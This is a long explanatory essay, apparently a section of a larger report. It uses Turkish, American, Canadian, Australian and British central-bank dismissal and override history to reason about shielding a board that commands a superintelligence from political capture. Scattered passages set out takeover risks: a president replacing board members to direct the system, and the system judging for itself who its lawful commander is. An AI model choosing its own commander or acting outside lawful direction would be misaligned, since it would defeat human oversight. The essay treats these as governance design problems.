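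Annual inflation fell from 68 per cent at the end of 2001 to 9 per cent at the end of 2004, and year-end inflation stayed between 6 and 11 per cent from 2005 to 2016. Three governors in a row served full terms. The law was only partly responsible, because governments in the early years also ran tight budgets under IMF supervision and hoped to join the European Union.

### What the 2018 decrees changed

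In July 2018 Turkey moved to a presidential system, which abolished the post of prime minister and put President Erdoğan in charge of the government. The outgoing cabinet issued Decree-Law 703 to adapt existing laws to the new system. The decree removed the governor's five-year term and the rule that deputy governors needed ten years' experience, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor* (2018). The president alone now appoints the governor and deputies, for four-year terms, according to *Governing Bodies*, part of the central bank's report for 2025.

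The decree-law did not change the clause on removal, which was still in the statute in July 2026. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that the 2019 order removing the first governor cited two articles on senior officials in general, one added to Decree-Law 375 and the other in Presidential Decree No. 3. The order of February 2024, as printed in Yetkin Report (2024), cited the same two articles. Erdoğan therefore never had to repeal the governor's special protection, because he treated the governor like any other senior official he could replace.

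The main opposition party challenged Decree-Law 703 in 2018, but the Constitutional Court did not publish its ruling until June 2024, after all five governors had left office. The court annulled the decree's changes to the governor's appointment and term, among many others. The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024) explains that parliament had authorized the cabinet only to fit old laws to the new constitution, and many provisions went further. According to Business Recorder, the court gave parliament twelve months to legislate.

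The ruling changed little. The justice minister argued that the president's power over senior appointments came from the constitution, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*. Two years later, the central bank law still had no new clause on the governor's term.

### Five governors in less than five years

| Governor | In office | Policy rate on arrival (per cent) | Policy rate on departure (per cent) | Annual inflation on departure (per cent) |
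|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 – July 2019 | 7.5 | 24 | 16 |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 – November 2020 | 24 | 10.25 | 12 |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 – March 2021 | 10.25 | 19 | 16 |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 – June 2023 | 19 | 8.5 | 40 |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 – February 2024 | 8.5 | 45 | 65 |

Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, while nearly all economists believe they reduce it. *Turkey's top court limits Erdoğan's economic powers*, by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group critical of Erdoğan, quotes him calling high rates "the mother of all evils". Governor Çetinkaya raised the policy rate to 24 per cent during a currency crisis in 2018 and kept it there as inflation fell. Erdoğan dismissed him on 6 July 2019 and told his party that the governor had ignored repeated requests for a cut.

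The lira fell by up to 3 per cent on the next trading day, then recovered. Uysal, the new governor, cut the rate by 4.25 points at his first meeting. Annual inflation fell below 9 per cent that October, mainly because the price jump of late 2018 had dropped out of the twelve-month comparison. For some months the president seemed to have been right. Eleven days after the dismissal, parliament passed a law transferring most of the bank's accumulated reserve funds to the Treasury. The president had just removed the governor who might have objected, as the Bundesbank's council successfully did in 1997 when the German government tried to take its gold profits.

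By May 2020 Uysal had lowered the rate to 8.25 per cent, below inflation, and state-owned banks were lending heavily to help businesses through the pandemic. The authorities sold foreign currency to support the lira, which still lost about a third of its value against the dollar during Uysal's time in office. The central bank raised the rate to 10.25 per cent in September, but the lira kept falling. On 7 November Erdoğan dismissed Uysal. The finance minister, Erdoğan's son-in-law Berat Albayrak, resigned the next day.

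Ağbal, a former finance minister from the ruling party, raised the rate to 15 per cent within two weeks and to 17 per cent in December. The lira recovered from about 8.5 per dollar to about 7 by February. On 18 March 2021 Ağbal raised the rate another two percentage points, twice what most analysts expected, and Erdoğan removed him a day later.

His successor, Kavcıoğlu, was a former member of parliament for the ruling party who had criticized the rate increases in a newspaper column. When markets opened on Monday 22 March, the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent, and the Istanbul stock exchange halted trading twice.

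Kavcıoğlu nevertheless left the rate at 19 per cent for six months. During 2021 Erdoğan also changed much of the committee that sets it. Deputy governors who lose their post also lose their seat on the committee. According to the CBRT's report for 2021, he replaced one deputy in March and another in May, and dismissed two more on 14 October, one of whom had served less than five months. The committee had made its first cut in September, and by December the rate had fallen to 14 per cent. The lira fell to 18 to the dollar before the government promised to compensate savers for further losses against foreign currencies.

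### The peak of 2022 and the return to high rates

Official inflation reached 85.5 per cent in October 2022. The bank was still cutting its interest rate, which fell to 8.5 per cent by February 2023. Erdoğan won re-election that May and then changed course. He brought back Mehmet Şimşek, a former finance minister whom investors trusted, and replaced Kavcıoğlu with Erkan, who had been a banker in the United States. She raised the rate by 36.5 percentage points in eight months. She left in February 2024, after newspapers alleged that her family was interfering in the bank's business. She denied the allegation and said she had resigned, but the decree recorded her departure as a removal.

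Her deputy, Fatih Karahan, took over and raised the rate to 50 per cent that March. Inflation peaked again at 75 per cent in May 2024 and then fell. Karahan was still governor at the end of November 2026, when he told a business audience in London that policy would stay tight until prices were stable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Central Bank to maintain tight policy, Karahan says*.

Annual inflation was 30.08 per cent that month, after two small monthly rises. Xinhua's *Türkiye's annual inflation ticks up to 30.08 pct in Nov* (2026) also reports that the bank had recently raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 15 to 21 per cent. The bank expects 13.5 per cent at the end of 2028, according to Gulf Times' *Turkish central bank raises inflation forecasts, pledges tight policy* (2026). After more than three years of orthodox policy, inflation is still about three times as high as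 it was before 2017. Karahan blames energy costs and says people's expectations of inflation have improved less than he had hoped. Businesses have seen five governors go, so they have reason to doubt how long a sixth can keep rates high.

### How much the dismissals mattered

The pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which raised prices everywhere, can explain some of Turkey's inflation, but probably not most of it, even though the country imports most of its energy. In December 2021, annual inflation was 7 per cent in the United States, 5 per cent in the euro area and 36 per cent in Turkey. Turkish inflation was already close to 50 per cent in January 2022, before Russia's full-scale invasion. When it peaked that October, inflation in the euro area, which also depended on imported gas, was under 11 per cent.

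The effects of the dismissals are harder to separate from those of Erdoğan's interest-rate doctrine, because he dismissed governors to impose it. Kavcıoğlu left the rate unchanged for six months, which allows a rough test. The lira stood at about 7.2 to the dollar before Ağbal's removal. Daily Sabah reported that it touched 8.29 when Erdoğan replaced a deputy governor at the end of the month, a loss of about 13 per cent with no change in the interest rate. Between the start of September and the end of the year, as Kavcıoğlu cut the rate, the lira lost more than a third of its remaining value. Most of the lira's fall therefore followed the cuts, though Ağbal would presumably not have made them.

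Two of the dismissals led to better policy. Ağbal replaced Uysal, and Erkan replaced Kavcıoğlu. Under the old law, Kavcıoğlu, who was appointed in March 2021, could have stayed until March 2026 and perhaps kept rates low throughout. A rule against dismissal protects bad governors as well as good ones, and on the model board a bad appointee could serve for fourteen years.

### Political pressure in other countries

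Political pressure on central banks is common, and Turkey is an extreme example. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used regular reports by country analysts to track pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. For each quarter, she recorded whether the reports described political pressure on the bank and whether the bank was resisting or giving in. About 10 per cent of the banks faced pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser policy. Over a slightly longer period, about 39 per cent faced it at least once, according to *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), which uses the same approach.

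Binder found that political pressure on central banks was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. It came more often from nationalist or left-wing governments and in countries with few checks on the executive. A summary of the work on the blog Econbrowser, also called *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, reports no overall correlation between a bank's legal independence and the pressure on it, although in poorer countries banks with more legal protection came under pressure slightly less often. Pressure predicted inflation, but legal independence did not.

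The method misses private pressure, and analysts may never report pressure on a bank that always obeys. High inflation could also cause the pressure, because it leads to high interest rates, which politicians then attack. Binder's results still fit those of Cukierman and colleagues, who found that turnover of governors predicted inflation in developing countries better than legal independence did. The four governors between Çetinkaya and Karahan lasted about fourteen months on average, almost the same as Argentina's governors in Cukierman's data.

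The effect of replacing a governor early seems to depend on the successor. The economists Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu found that removing a governor early tended to raise inflation when the successor was an ally of the government. Ağbal was an exception, an ally who raised rates sharply.

Protecting governors from dismissal may also lead politicians to seek control through appointments instead. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments chose particular governors. They found that appointments had become more political since the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to insulate central banks, and that political appointments were associated with worse inflation and less stable financial systems. A president who could not dismiss members of the model board would similarly have a strong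 reason to choose them for loyalty, and those members would have far more power than a central banker.

### What would take the place of the exchange rate

Investors could judge Ağbal's dismissal without attending any meetings. They knew what his successor had written about interest rates, they stood to lose money if he acted on it, and they could sell their lira. By Monday morning, everyone in Turkey could see that the lira had fallen.

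Official statistics are slower and easier to dispute. Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026) reports that ENAG, a group of independent researchers, put annual inflation for November 2026 at 44.57 per cent, against the official 30.08. In January 2022 Erdoğan replaced the head of the statistics agency, weeks after it published the highest inflation figure in nineteen years.

The lira's falls did not always change policy. In November 2020 they led to Ağbal's appointment and four months of higher rates. The fall after his dismissal in March 2021 did not bring him back, though it may explain why Kavcıoğlu waited until September to cut rates. Policy fully reversed only in June 2023, after Erdoğan had secured re-election.

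Suppose a president dismissed four members of the model board one Friday night and appointed loyal successors. If the news came out, share prices and the currency might fall on Monday. But investors would not know what the new majority had told the superintelligence to do, because the board would not have to publish its instructions. Investors would also care mainly about their own losses, so share prices might well rise if the commander used the system to raise company profits and spy on the opposition.

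In March 2025, Turkish police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's strongest rival. The lira fell by more than a tenth at one point that day. The central bank steadied it by selling foreign currency and, the following month, raising interest rates, while İmamoğlu remained in jail.

Market feedback would be weaker still because the harm could come much sooner. Inflation peaked nineteen months after Ağbal's dismissal, which gave Erdoğan time to change his mind. A new commander could give a superintelligence harmful orders within an hour of taking over, including orders to prop up the markets. Foreign governments would have a stronger motive than investors to respond, but they might respond by putting their military forces on alert.

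A waiting period would help more than any market. The superintelligence's standing instructions could require it to announce any unscheduled change in the board's membership and to accept no new goals for sixty days afterwards. Courts, legislators and allies could then react before any harm was done. The power to change that one instruction would have to lie outside the board, so that the new majority could not cancel the delay.

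A superintelligence would also need a rule for recognizing its lawful commander. In 2019 a decree removed Çetinkaya as governor of Turkey's central bank although he was still governor under a statute, and the bank's staff followed the decree. If the superintelligence accepts publication in the official gazette as proof, a president could replace its commander by publishing a decree there, even an unlawful one. If it judges for itself whether a dismissal was lawful, it is choosing who commands it. It could wait for a court to rule, but in Turkey that took almost six years.

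## The United States rulings of June 2026 on firing agency heads

In August 2025 President Trump declared that he had dismissed Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. The Federal Reserve's leaders did not try to carry out his order, whereas the staff of Turkey's central bank had complied when President Erdoğan dismissed their governor in 2019. Cook sued, and within two weeks a federal judge ordered the Federal Reserve's leaders to let her stay. She was still in office in November 2026.

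On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place the judge's order protecting Cook. In another case that day, it ruled that the president may dismiss at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, which most independent agencies do. A board in command of a superintelligence would need the same protection as Cook, but under the second ruling the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

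### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Seila Law*

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent when the president appoints senior officials but does not mention dismissing them, except through impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court considered President Wilson's dismissal of the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court struck down the requirement, reasoning that presidents cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove the people who do it for them.

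Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court made a large exception. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, two years into a seven-year term. Roosevelt gave no reason, though the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It said that the FTC investigated for Congress and recommended remedies to the courts, so its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and involved no executive power.

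Congress later created dozens of agencies whose heads the president could dismiss only for cause. The model board has the form the 1935 decision protected, with several expert members serving fixed terms. But later rulings undermined that decision's reasoning. The Court decided in 1976 that suing lawbreakers is an executive task, and in 1983 that writing binding rules under a statute is one too. In 1988 it admitted that the FTC of 1935 had some powers that would now count as executive.

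*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency with a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The Court refused to extend the 1935 exception to an agency led by one person, and said it covered only agencies that assist Congress or the courts with specified duties. The Court struck down the director's protection but left the bureau and its powers in place.

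### The Federal Trade Commission case

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's last two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, which considered itself bound by the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court suspended that decision while it considered the case, so she remained out of office. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court decided against her by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

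Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Constitutional Convention's choice in 1787 to have a single president. Most American states then had governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and some delegates wanted several people to share national executive power. Alexander Hamilton defended the convention's choice, arguing that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility" because voters cannot tell which member to blame.

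Roberts also relied on what lawyers call the Decision of 1789. While creating departments of foreign affairs, war and the treasury, the first Congress debated at length who could dismiss their heads. James Madison argued that the Constitution already gave the president this power. Congress replaced wording that might have seemed to grant the power with wording that assumed the president had it. Roberts took this to mean that Congress could not limit the power.

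Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the House in 1789 had debated whether the president had a removal power at all, not whether Congress could set conditions on it. She also thought the long practice of creating protected agencies deserved weight, but Roberts replied that popularity does not make a practice lawful.

Under the ruling's broad test, an agency that carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and in 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts placed this work well within the "heartland of executive power" and so did not define where executive power ends. He left open how the ruling applies to some specialized courts, to bodies that only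 investigate and inform, and to functions that the executive branch has traditionally not handled, for which his example was the Federal Reserve.

### What the Court decided about Cook

The accusation against Cook concerns two mortgages she took out in 2021, before joining the Federal Reserve. She borrowed $203,000 for a property in Michigan and, two weeks later, $540,000 for one in Georgia, and described each as her principal residence. Lenders often charge less for a principal residence. In August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency publicly accused her of fraud, which she denies. Within half an hour Trump posted that she must resign, and five days later he fired her.

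The administration accepted that Congress could protect governors from dismissal over policy, but it argued that courts could not review the president's judgement of what counted as cause. If they could, it argued, any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough. It also argued that no court could keep a governor in office while the case continued, even if the dismissal was unlawful. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected all three arguments by five votes to four, because accepting any one of them would have turned removal for cause into removal at will.

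The majority set a "substantial threshold" for cause. Courts should consider how serious the misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether it shows unfitness for the job or the president merely wants a more agreeable replacement. Before a dismissal, the governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. This can all be done in writing.

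The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would justify removing Cook. It rejected her argument that only misconduct in office or ineligibility for the post could justify removal, and said that the president could try again with a proper procedure.

### Hamilton's bank and Jackson's veto

The Federal Reserve's governors write rules for banks and can fine those that break them, so by the test in *Slaughter* they exercise executive power. The majority exempted them because of a tradition it traced to the Revolutionary War. Congress had printed so much money to pay for the war that its currency was almost worthless. In 1781 Congress gave the task of providing a sound currency to the Bank of North America, whose directors answered to private shareholders. The bank was a purely national institution only briefly.

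In 1790 Hamilton, by then Treasury secretary, proposed a successor bank and wanted it "under a private not a public Direction". He expected a government to misuse a bank it controlled whenever it was short of money. He thought even the suspicion of misuse would ruin the bank's credit, and would be most damaging in emergencies, when the country most needed the bank. This is an early version of the credibility argument that economists later expressed in equations.

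Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and let the charter expire 20 years later. Financial disorder after the War of 1812 changed many minds, including Madison's, and Congress created a Second Bank in 1816. The president appointed five of its 25 directors and could remove them, while private shareholders chose the other 20.

President Andrew Jackson objected to a national bank that he could not control. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter, told voters that the bank made the rich richer, and easily won re-election. The next year he dismissed a Treasury secretary who refused to withdraw the government's deposits from it. The United States then had no central bank until Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, after five major financial panics.

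Roberts told this story as a warning against political control of money, and it also shows that protecting an agency's leaders from dismissal can achieve little. Jackson could not remove most of the bank's directors, but he could block its charter and replace the officials who controlled its deposits. A superintelligence depends on electricity, chips and data centres, and a president who could not dismiss the model board might still dismiss the officials who provide them.

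### Objections from the dissenting justices

Justice Clarence Thomas thought the historical comparison failed. The early banks were corporations that managed their own property. They did not officially set monetary policy, write rules or punish anyone, and Hamilton had defended the First Bank as legal because its powers concerned only its own property. According to Thomas, the founders of the Federal Reserve knew they were breaking with American tradition. One of them, the German-born banker Paul Warburg, wanted to copy Germany's Reichsbank, and President Wilson insisted on adding a government board. That board can now fine a bank $1 million a day for failing to report. Thomas concluded that its members hold executive power and that the president may dismiss them at will.

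The majority answered that the early banks had acted as a watchdog over state banks, and that the principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy could carry over to a more powerful institution. This argument justifies independence in setting interest rates better than independence in fining banks. The majority seems to have recognized this, since it added that Congress could not necessarily give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Giving the Federal Reserve command of a superintelligence is therefore a risky way to protect the commander from being fired.

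Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected mainly to the Court's haste. The lawsuit was 21 days old when it reached the Supreme Court, and the record did not contain the mortgage applications. Alito would have ruled only on the two grounds the lower courts had used. He thought both were wrong, because misconduct before taking office can be cause for removal and Cook had no property right in her job that entitled her to a hearing under the Constitution. He took no position on whether the Constitution permits the governors' protection from removal, because the administration had not challenged it.

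Justice Amy Coney Barrett's objection was the most awkward because she had joined the majority in *Slaughter*. She found *Cook* in "serious tension" with that ruling and asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" The Court had settled in a few paragraphs a question that neither side had argued. It had not said whether all the Federal Reserve's existing powers were close enough to monetary policy, or whether history might justify other exceptions.

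In a practical defence, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that if the Court had left the governors' status open, people would have wondered whether the president could immediately remove several of them, and the uncertainty could have shaken the world economy. Only he and Roberts joined both majorities, but the exception is more secure than that suggests. Five justices have endorsed it, three have not committed themselves, and only Thomas said that it violates the Constitution.

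### The renewed attempt to remove Cook

The administration soon tried again to fire Cook, as the Court had invited it to. By early August it had demanded that she respond to the allegations, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). On 9 October the president set up a committee to investigate her, with a hearing at the White House in early November that she "shall" attend, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The White House calls it a "committee of inquiry", the phrase Roberts had used in his opinion for a panel that President Taft convened before firing two customs officials.

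The committee's members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he chose to head the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. They will advise on whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" in October but did not rule out that she would appear, according to ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). On 3 November officials warned that the committee might hold her absence against her.

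The White House moved the hearing to 14 December. In a letter dated 16 November, Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said that Cook would not attend on the terms offered. EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that she would consider appearing before a different panel if she had time to assess the evidence. Lowell also wrote that the committee was a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide whether a hearing before three of the president's own appointees is a fair chance to respond, and whether the mortgages amount to cause.

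By mid-November 2026 the for-cause rule had therefore kept Cook in office nearly fifteen months longer than removal at will would have. But throughout that time she was setting interest rates while the president looked for a lawful way to fire her. The majority worried that governors would think about removal when voting if they knew any old misstep could be a pretext for it, and its ruling has not ended that pressure.

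Keeping an official in place during a lawsuit would be more dangerous if the official helped control a superintelligence. Cook has one of twelve votes on interest rates, while a member of the model board has one of seven. A corrupt member could help direct the system for more than a year while the courts considered the evidence, much of which might be secret. The law could let a judge suspend the member's vote during the case, but a president might then bring weak charges just to obtain the suspension.

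### Testing the model board

If Congress created the model board and a president dismissed four of its members over a policy disagreement, those members could win in court only by showing that commanding a superintelligence was not an executive task. A system that looked for tax fraud, allocated electricity or enforced safety rules would be carrying out laws against private parties, as the FTC does, so its commanders would be exercising core executive power.

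The members could reply that setting goals is closer to legislating, but the Court already treats filling in the details of a statute as executive work. A mandate so loose that the board was really making law would raise another problem. On the day in 1935 that it decided *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court struck down a statute that gave the president almost unlimited freedom to write codes of fair competition for industry, because Congress had given away its power to legislate. The Court has rarely struck down a statute on that ground since, but an instruction to use a superintelligence "for the security and welfare of the people" would give it a strong reason to do so.

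The board's case would be even weaker if the superintelligence controlled weapons. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief of the armed forces, and the War Department was one of the three departments Congress had in mind in 1789. An instruction from the board to fire missiles or drones would be an order to the armed forces from someone other than their commander. If the president had lawfully ordered an attack, the board's refusal to fire would be just as hard to defend.

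The commander-in-chief clause does not give the president control of everything useful in a war. In 1952 the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, even though he said the troops in Korea needed the steel. Congress also declares war, pays for the armed forces and makes rules for them, so it could probably forbid the superintelligence to operate weapons. The board might then claim control of the civilian uses. But a system that plans supply routes, reads satellite images and finds flaws in foreign computer networks would be part of almost every military operation, and the president could still rely on *Slaughter* for the rest.

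The founding era offers little precedent for the board. The governors' councils of the 1770s are the closest precedent for command by a group, and the Convention rejected them. Slaughter's lawyers pointed to early boards such as the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 with the chief justice and the vice president among its members. Roberts answered that the president could have excluded even those two from the commission's work, though he could not have removed them from their main offices. The First and Second Banks of the United States influenced credit, but they never directed soldiers or enforced laws. The Court also mentioned the Federal Reserve's private regional banks, which help set policy. The model board has no private members, since the president appoints all seven.

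The best argument for an exception would be Hamilton's point about suspicion. Foreign governments that suspected a president of controlling the superintelligence might prepare for an attack, and the harm could far exceed a loss of confidence in the dollar. Barrett's question about other exceptions leaves room for this argument. But Kavanaugh stressed the economic danger of removing the governors' protection and still gave the most constitutional weight to the history of central banking, and superintelligence has no such history.

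If the board lost, the Court would probably do what it did in *Seila Law* and strike out only the protection from dismissal. The board would keep its funding and its authority over the superintelligence, but the president could dismiss all seven members at will. A law meant to keep command away from the president would then give the president a convenient way to exercise it. Congress could guard against this by writing into the law that the board's authority ends if the members lose their protection, and that the system then suspends all but a few essential services, which would at least force Congress to decide again.

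### What could replace legal protection

A constitutional amendment would remove the legal doubt. It needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block it. An amendment would also protect the board much better than the Bundesbank's ordinary statute protected its council. But the states have not ratified an amendment since 1992. A flawed design would also be as hard to correct as to adopt, though an amendment that set up the board for a limited period would reduce that risk.

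Congress could instead charter a private company to own the superintelligence, with shareholders choosing most of the directors, as they did at the Second Bank. The company could direct its own system to design medicines without exercising executive power. If the company began to act for the state, a government agency would probably have to approve its decisions, as in the FINRA-style plans for regulating AI. That agency's head would answer to the president. Shareholders would also command a system that the arrangement's designers had thought too powerful for an elected president.

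Presidents could also leave the board alone by custom, as Sunstein suggested for an AI commission whose members had no legal protection. Early American history is discouraging. Most presidents before Jackson dismissed officials sparingly, although they believed they could do so freely. Jackson then fired hundreds for personal and partisan reasons, and even his fiercest critics in the Senate conceded that he had the power to. For such a custom to work, every president would have to follow it, including one about to lose office.

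A more modest plan would fit the rulings better. Congress can prohibit uses of a superintelligence by law, and only another law could then change those prohibitions. It can also make emergency powers expire and set up its own auditor to read the system's instructions and report breaches, since *Slaughter* leaves Congress free to create independent bodies that help it with its own work. But it probably could not require a committee of legislators to approve each emergency instruction. In 1983 the Court struck down a procedure that let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a new law, which put nearly 300 similar provisions in doubt. A president could still order officials to ignore the prohibitions, so their effect would depend largely on who could change the system's standing instructions.

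### Countries without this doctrine

Most other democracies have no rule that gives all executive power to one elected person. Germany's parliament protected the Bundesbank's council by ordinary law, and the British Parliament could create the model board with one act and abolish it with another. Military command would still be difficult in some of these countries. Germany's constitution gives command to the defence minister, and to the chancellor once parliament declares the country under attack, so a German board would also need an amendment to command weapons. For civilian uses, these legislatures could choose how much independence to grant and what power to keep for themselves. Canada, Australia and Britain have each kept a written power to overrule the central bank.

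## Canada, Australia and Britain: written powers to overrule the central bank

In 1961 the Canadian government disagreed with its central bank over interest rates but had no legal way to give it orders, so it asked parliament to declare the governor's job vacant. Canada later gave its finance minister the power to overrule the bank openly, and deliberately made that power awkward to use.

### The Coyne affair

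James Coyne became governor of the Bank of Canada in January 1955 for a seven-year term. He held office "during good behaviour", so he could not be removed for disagreeing with ministers. He worried most about inflation and kept interest rates above American levels while unemployment rose to about 7 per cent. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, said that the government had no power over the Bank and was not responsible for what it did, although he had said the opposite five years earlier, when he was in opposition.

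Coyne gave 14 speeches between November 1959 and June 1961, according to *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2008). He criticized the government's deficits and told Canadians that they were living beyond their means. In June 1960 a group of economists wrote to Fleming calling for Coyne to go. Siklos examined Coyne's record using the unrevised output figures published at the time. He concluded that policy was too tight for about two quarters and that the Bank then quickly loosened it. He judged the case against Coyne "not proven".

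The government asked Coyne to resign on 30 May 1961, and he refused. Ministers then attacked him over his pension, which the Bank's directors had raised from $12,000 to $25,000 a year. A senior finance official had attended the directors' meeting, but the government took more than a year to object, as Chant (2022) notes in *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence*. The House of Commons, where Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's Conservatives had a huge majority, passed a bill declaring the governor's office vacant. But the Liberals still controlled the Senate, whose banking committee heard Coyne's evidence and found in his favour. The full Senate agreed. Coyne (1961) called the vote a vindication and resigned the same day, 13 July.

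Coyne thought the government should have final authority over economic policy, and that a governor who could not in good conscience carry out its wishes should resign. But the law gave Fleming no formal way to state those wishes. This gap let Fleming blame Coyne for high interest rates without having to choose a rate himself.

### Rasminsky's directive

Coyne's deputy, Louis Rasminsky, set conditions for succeeding him. Rasminsky (1961) wanted the law to make the Bank normally responsible for monetary policy, but to give a government that disapproved "the right and the responsibility to direct the Bank". Parliament adopted his plan in 1967.

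Section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) lets the finance minister issue a written directive that the Bank must obey. The minister must first consult the governor and obtain the cabinet's approval, and the directive must be specific and apply for a stated period. It must appear at once in the official gazette and go before parliament within fifteen days, though parliament does not vote on it.

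Rasminsky also wanted governors to resign if they disagreed with the government's policy. The Act does not require this, but the Bank of Canada's question-and-answer page *The Bank's management* says a directive would most likely lead the governor to resign. A minister who overruled the Bank would therefore have to defend both the new policy and the loss of the governor. According to Chant, no minister had issued a directive by 2022, although former governor John Crow has suggested that a government considered it at least once.

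### Australia keeps its override

Australia's power dates from 1951 and is now in section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959. If the treasurer and the Reserve Bank's board cannot agree, the board puts its case in writing. The government can then settle the matter by an order of the governor-general, and the treasurer must present the order and both sides' statements to parliament. No government had used the power by 2024, according to a parliamentary committee report.

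In 2023 an independent review advised the Australian government to repeal the power. The reviewers argued that it weakened the Bank's credibility and that inflation had been higher in countries where governments intervened. They told the committee that comparable countries had no such power in their central bank laws, although Canada and Britain do. According to the Australian Citizens Party, which campaigned to keep the power, two former governors and a former treasurer opposed repeal and warned that it might endanger the Bank's independence. The Coyne affair supports their warning, because a government with no lawful way to change the policy tried to remove the governor.

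The government's bill to carry out the review's recommendations included the repeal of section 11, the override power, but the bill lost the main opposition's support in September 2024. InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation* reports that the Greens then offered their votes if the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, would force an immediate cut in interest rates. He refused, and they settled for concessions that included keeping section 11. Parliament passed the reforms that November.

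One drawback of having any override, as the Greens' demand shows, is that other politicians will press ministers to use it. Salib and Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, found the same pressure in Britain, where one member of parliament wanted the Treasury to order the Bank of England to put the Queen's portrait on banknotes in time for her coronation. They note that members have made far fewer such requests about the Treasury's narrower powers.

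### Britain's reserve power

The banknote request relied on a 1946 law that let the Treasury give the Bank of England any direction it thought necessary in the public interest. The Treasury did not have to publish these directions. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor who introduced the law, said secrecy might be necessary in a war or a serious international crisis.

When Britain made the Bank independent in 1998, parliament removed monetary policy from this general power and created a much narrower one. Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury direct monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. A direction lapses after 28 days unless both houses of parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. A minister told parliament that the pound's forced exit from the European exchange rate system in 1992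 would probably not have qualified, but that an oil shock like the Gulf War's might. As of 2020, the Treasury had never used section 19.

After the 2008 crisis, parliament added a power for the Treasury to direct the Bank's rescues of failing banks. The Treasury can keep such a direction from parliament if publishing it would ruin a secret rescue, but it has promised to tell the chairs of two parliamentary committees immediately and in confidence.

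### Why nobody has used these powers

One explanation is that governments fear the publicity. During the 2007–08 crisis the chancellor, Alistair Darling, wanted the Bank of England to lend more freely and asked his officials whether the 1946 law allowed him to order it to do so. They told him it might, but he decided that a public row with the governor would be disastrous at such a time. The law did not require him to publish an order, but Treasury officials doubted that they could keep one secret for long. Fear of publicity therefore deterred an override in an emergency, when one might be most useful.

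The other explanation is that central banks give in before ministers need to use the power. Susanne Lohmann's model, in which a government incurs a penalty for overruling the central bank, predicts this. Tax Research UK's *Bank of England independence is just a charade* (2020) claims that the Bank has always done what the Treasury wanted because section 19 leaves it little choice.

History before the 1990s shows that a government's failure to use its power to overrule the central bank is weak evidence of the bank's independence. Until 1997 the chancellor decided British interest rates, and the 1946 law guaranteed that the chancellor would win any dispute, yet no chancellor ever issued a direction. Australian politicians also influenced interest rates for decades without using section 11, according to The Nightly's *Reserve Bank*. Both countries therefore left these powers unused even when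 their central banks were largely under political control, just as they have since.

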